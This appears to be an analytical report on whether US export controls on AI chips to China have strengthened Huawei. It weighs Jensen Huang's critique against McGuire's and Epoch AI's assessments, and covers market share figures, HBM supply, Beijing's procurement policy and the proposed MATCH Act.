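Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known critic of the controls, says US policy has "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls*, 2026). On this view, companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Their money pays for Huawei's next chip, and their engineers learn to use its tools. Huawei would then grow in a protected market, which Huang values at $50 billion, until it could compete abroad. In his written testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that the United States does best when the whole world builds its AI on American technology.

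McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the same company, Huawei, "evidence that the controls are working". McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI also thinks the controls have made it much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. On this view, Huawei has plenty of customers but lacks parts. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) also describes access to advanced logic, memory and packaging as still "severely constrained", and finds that the gap between demand and supply is widening.

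Some supporters of the controls want them to go further. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang and Amodei both have money at stake, because Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

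Huang and McGuire are partly talking about different things. Huang is worried about who supplies China, while McGuire is worried about how much compute China has. Both can be right, because a country can buy a larger share of its chips at home and still have fewer chips than it would without tighter controls.

### Nvidia's lost share

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary a lot:

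| Who gave the figure | Period | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% |
| Bernstein, a broker | 2024 | 66% |
| IDC, a market research firm | First half of 2026 | 34% |
| Huang | 2026 | Zero |
| Bernstein | Forecast for the coming years | About 8% |

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The Nvidia figure is hard to reconcile with a share of zero. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300, as 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) points out.

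IDC's figures also imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter of the ban, which would account for only about 380,000 of them. IDC is therefore probably counting weaker cards, smuggled chips or both, while Huang seems to mean licensed sales of data center chips.

Huawei's Eric Xu claims that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admits that good statistics are hard to get (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). In June, IDC still counted Nvidia slightly ahead.

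These figures don't show that Huawei made more chips because Nvidia sold fewer. If Nvidia had 66 percent of a market and then left it, Chinese suppliers' share would rise to 100 percent even if they made no more chips than before. By IDC's numbers, Nvidia's half-year shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000.

### Demand: more orders, higher prices

Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Its output should grow from about 550,000 to 880,000 H100e over the same period, which implies revenue of around $13,600 per H100e in both years. The forecast increase therefore depends on selling more compute at about the same price.

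That supports Huang's argument, but orders did not make most of the growth possible. Huawei built the 910Cs from memory and dies it had already stored or smuggled. The 950PR is a better example of demand leading to more chips, because Huawei designed it around memory that Chinese factories can probably make in quantity. Guaranteed customers seem to increase production when parts are available.

Even so, Huawei cannot keep up with demand. Tom's Hardware expected the planned 750,000 950PRs to fall short, and reported that their price had risen about 20 percent. Price quotes for the 950DT later rose sharply too. Huawei based its $12 billion forecast on orders it already had, so the forecast may not reflect the later price increases.

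Keeping out H200s therefore did little to raise Huawei's output in 2026, but higher prices still help the company. It will probably make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, so charging $5,000 more for each would bring in more than $5 billion a year, which it could spend on factories.

### Investment: a faster start in memory

Huawei started building before profits from captive customers came in. Its equipment purchases in 2024 cost about as much as it earned from AI chips in all of 2025. This suggests that fear of losing foreign suppliers, together with state support, did more to start the building program than those profits did.

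The plans have kept growing. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to 500,000 by 2030. At 25 chips per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would yield 30 million Ascend 950s a year, nearly 30 times what Huawei will make in 2026. SMIC will use most of those wafers for other chips, but Huawei will clearly run short of something else before it runs short of logic capacity.

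Memory is the clearest case of a control causing investment. While Chinese firms could buy Samsung's HBM, CXMT had little reason to make its own. It is now expanding into HBM even though ordinary memory earns it more. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could use ten times as many wafers for HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. The US ban very probably made much of this expansion happen sooner.

Huawei has also lost far more chips to the ban than it has gained from it so far. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough memory, Huawei could have made over four times its likely output in 2026, and that Chinese HBM alone will not support even that likely output until 2028. The ban could leave Huawei better off only some years after that, and only if CXMT's expansion goes well.

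Controls have changed what Chinese companies invest in as well as how much. SMIC will probably be unable to print much finer patterns this decade, so Huawei plans to fit more transistors into a chip by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI notes that US rules do not explicitly cover many of the tools for bonding the layers, and thinks this probably influenced Huawei's choice.

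One sign of this investment is that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, though not all of the machines sold to China will be for Huawei's chips. LogicFolding may be the best example of controls encouraging a new technology, but Huawei does not plan to use it in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much better process.

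### Learning: what happened after DeepSeek's failure

Supporters of the controls often cite DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Ascends. DeepSeek's next big release, V4, is better evidence for Huang. DeepSeek optimized the model, which came out in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and CANN software, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and Huawei's systems could run V4 on the first day. Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their clouds within hours.

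This was progress in serving models, which is much easier than training them. Huawei also reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing lab, released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips. But Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does, and an image generator needs far less compute than a leading language model. In July 2026 Li still put Nvidia well ahead for the largest training runs (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

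According to Epoch AI, Huawei could catch up with help from leading labs, which push chips to their limits and find faults that ordinary customers never notice. Huawei can then fix its software and learn what the next generation of models will need from its hardware. Chinese labs publish many of their models, so they may also be more willing than Western labs to explain to Huawei how those models work. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), and it has been connecting its CANN software to the tools that developers already use. Epoch AI thinks this process is still at an early stage.

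If better software let the 910C reach its rated performance, each chip would do about a quarter more work than in DeepSeek's tests. The gain would last even if the US later dropped its controls.

The other routes to compute slow this learning. A lab that can train on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia has little reason to spend months fixing faults in CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access restricts some of this renting, so it may do more to improve Huawei's training software than the earlier controls did. If Huang is right about learning, the effect should grow as enforcement improves.

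### Would Beijing favor Chinese chips anyway?

US controls are only one reason Chinese companies buy Ascend chips. Beijing requires them to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). It has also told them to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A month later, the Financial Times reported that officials had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a government procurement list. In its forecast for Nvidia, Bernstein assumes both US restrictions and a push for Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80 percent of demand.

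Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei and eight years before the controls on AI chips. Some preference for Chinese chips would probably exist today even without the US controls.

But the earlier policy had little effect on AI companies. If Nvidia really had 95 percent of the market before the controls, eight years of subsidies had not persuaded many customers to switch. Officials would have found it hard to make companies give up much better chips that every foreign competitor could still buy. The controls removed that problem by forcing companies to find other suppliers, and they gave Beijing a strong argument that American supply was unreliable. Beijing would probably have had the same aim without the controls, but it probably would not have strictly limited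 imports so soon.

McGuire explained Beijing's refusal of the H20 differently. In December 2025 he called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get Washington to approve stronger chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. A lasting wish to protect Chinese suppliers now seems a more likely explanation, though Beijing may have been holding out for even better chips.

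This weakens the case for loosening the controls more than it weakens Huang's account of the past. Even if the controls created Huawei's protected market, loosening them would not reopen that market to Nvidia unless Beijing agreed.

### Why machines and memory are different

A ban on foreign AI chips removes Huawei's competitors. A ban on machines or HBM removes things that Huawei and its suppliers need. Whether the controls help Huawei depends on which of these Washington restricts:

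| | Machines and HBM restricted | Machines and HBM freely sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign AI chips restricted** | Huawei has plenty of customers but cannot make enough chips | Huawei has plenty of customers and can expand quickly |
| **Foreign AI chips freely sold** | Huawei has few parts and strong competition, and China imports a lot of compute | Huawei can expand but has to compete with Nvidia |

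Huang's argument is strongest in the top right cell. China was close to that situation for memory until the HBM ban of December 2024, and Huawei built up its stockpile before then.

Beijing's choices suggest that it finds the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more painful than those on chips. In the 2025 trade talks it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, and in 2026 it rejected most of the finished chips that Washington offered.

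Restricting chipmaking machines also creates protected customers for Chinese toolmakers and memory makers, but replacing foreign machines usually takes longer than replacing foreign chips. A Chinese lab can already run many models on Ascend chips, whereas Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give US allies 150 days to match American export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. After that, foreign companies could face penalties and lose access to the US market. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, says blocking this equipment is necessary to hold back China's chip industry.

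In early December 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the bill to the annual defense act and pass it before the holidays. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed a package of chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval the package needed. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS does not allow those sales now, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from deciding to allow them.

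The MATCH Act could affect DUV machines, which SMIC uses for logic and CXMT uses for memory. SMIC already has far more capacity than Huawei's Ascend AI chips need, so a ban on new machines would not reduce their output soon. It could do more damage to CXMT, whose plans for HBM depend on expanding. Limits on servicing would work faster because they affect machines that Chinese factories already own, and stockpiled spare parts would not replace visits from ASML's engineers.

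The 150 days would give Chinese buyers time to order ahead, five times as long as the notice that let them buy 7 million stacks of HBM in December 2024. They would probably gain less this time, since a lithography machine takes much longer to make than a memory chip and ASML cannot have many in stock. The risk of stockpiling is greater for spare parts and simpler machines.

Allies would bear much of the cost. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JP Morgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The Dutch government objects to Washington applying its laws abroad, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should negotiate export controls rather than impose them on each other. If European and Japanese officials enforce the rules reluctantly, China could have a stronger reason to replace foreign machines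 while still getting enough of them to keep expanding. Beijing also objected in July, calling the planned measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Evidence to watch through 2028

Nvidia's market share and Huawei's revenue will not settle the argument. Both sides expect Nvidia's share to stay low while the controls last, and Huawei's revenue can rise because it makes more chips or because each one costs more. Some other developments would be more informative:

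| What to watch | Would favor Huang | Would favor McGuire and Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend output and prices | Output beats forecasts while prices fall | Prices rise while output stays near forecasts |
| Chinese HBM | CXMT passes 55,000 HBM wafers a month before the end of 2027, with good yields | CXMT still makes small quantities in 2028 |
| Training | Leading labs choose Ascends for their largest models | Labs keep looking for smuggled or rented Nvidia chips |
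| Exports | Huawei sells large numbers of AI chips abroad | Huawei still cannot fill its orders in China |

The evidence in the training row would be most convincing if labs chose Ascends while they could still get Nvidia chips. A lab with no alternative may use Ascends and fall further behind. Higher output would also need checking, because Huawei could achieve it with smuggled memory.

The November 2026 rule is a fairly good test of whether tighter controls speed up production, because Epoch AI published its forecasts two months earlier and they show what to expect without the rule. But an Ascend spends about eight months in production, so any extra chips that Huawei ships before the summer of 2027 will come from wafers that SMIC started before the rule. New factories or memory lines would take even longer to show an effect.
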